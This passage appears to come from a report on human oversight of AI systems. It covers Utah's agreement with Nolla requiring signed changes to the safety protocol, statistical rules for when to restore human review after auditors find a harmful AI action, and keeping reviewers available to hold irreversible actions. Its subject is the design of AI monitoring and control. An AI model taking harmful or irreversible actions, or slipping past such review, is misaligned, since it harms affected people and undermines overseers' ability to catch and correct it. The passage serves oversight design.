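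Utah's agreement with Nolla has a similar safeguard against unnoticed changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. The state can also end a pilot at any time.

One harmful action doesn't always justify restoring review permanently. If auditors have thoroughly checked 10,000 actions and found one harmful one, the upper limit on p is about 0.047%, still below the 0.085% threshold. The organization should restore review while it looks for the cause, and can drop it again if the cause was isolated. If auditors found one harmful action in only 2,000, the upper limit is 0.24%, and review should stay in place until there is more evidence.

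Restoring review also requires people who can still do it. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a share of decisions for people so they maintain their skills. The organization should know who would do the reviews and have the software hold irreversible actions until those people are available.
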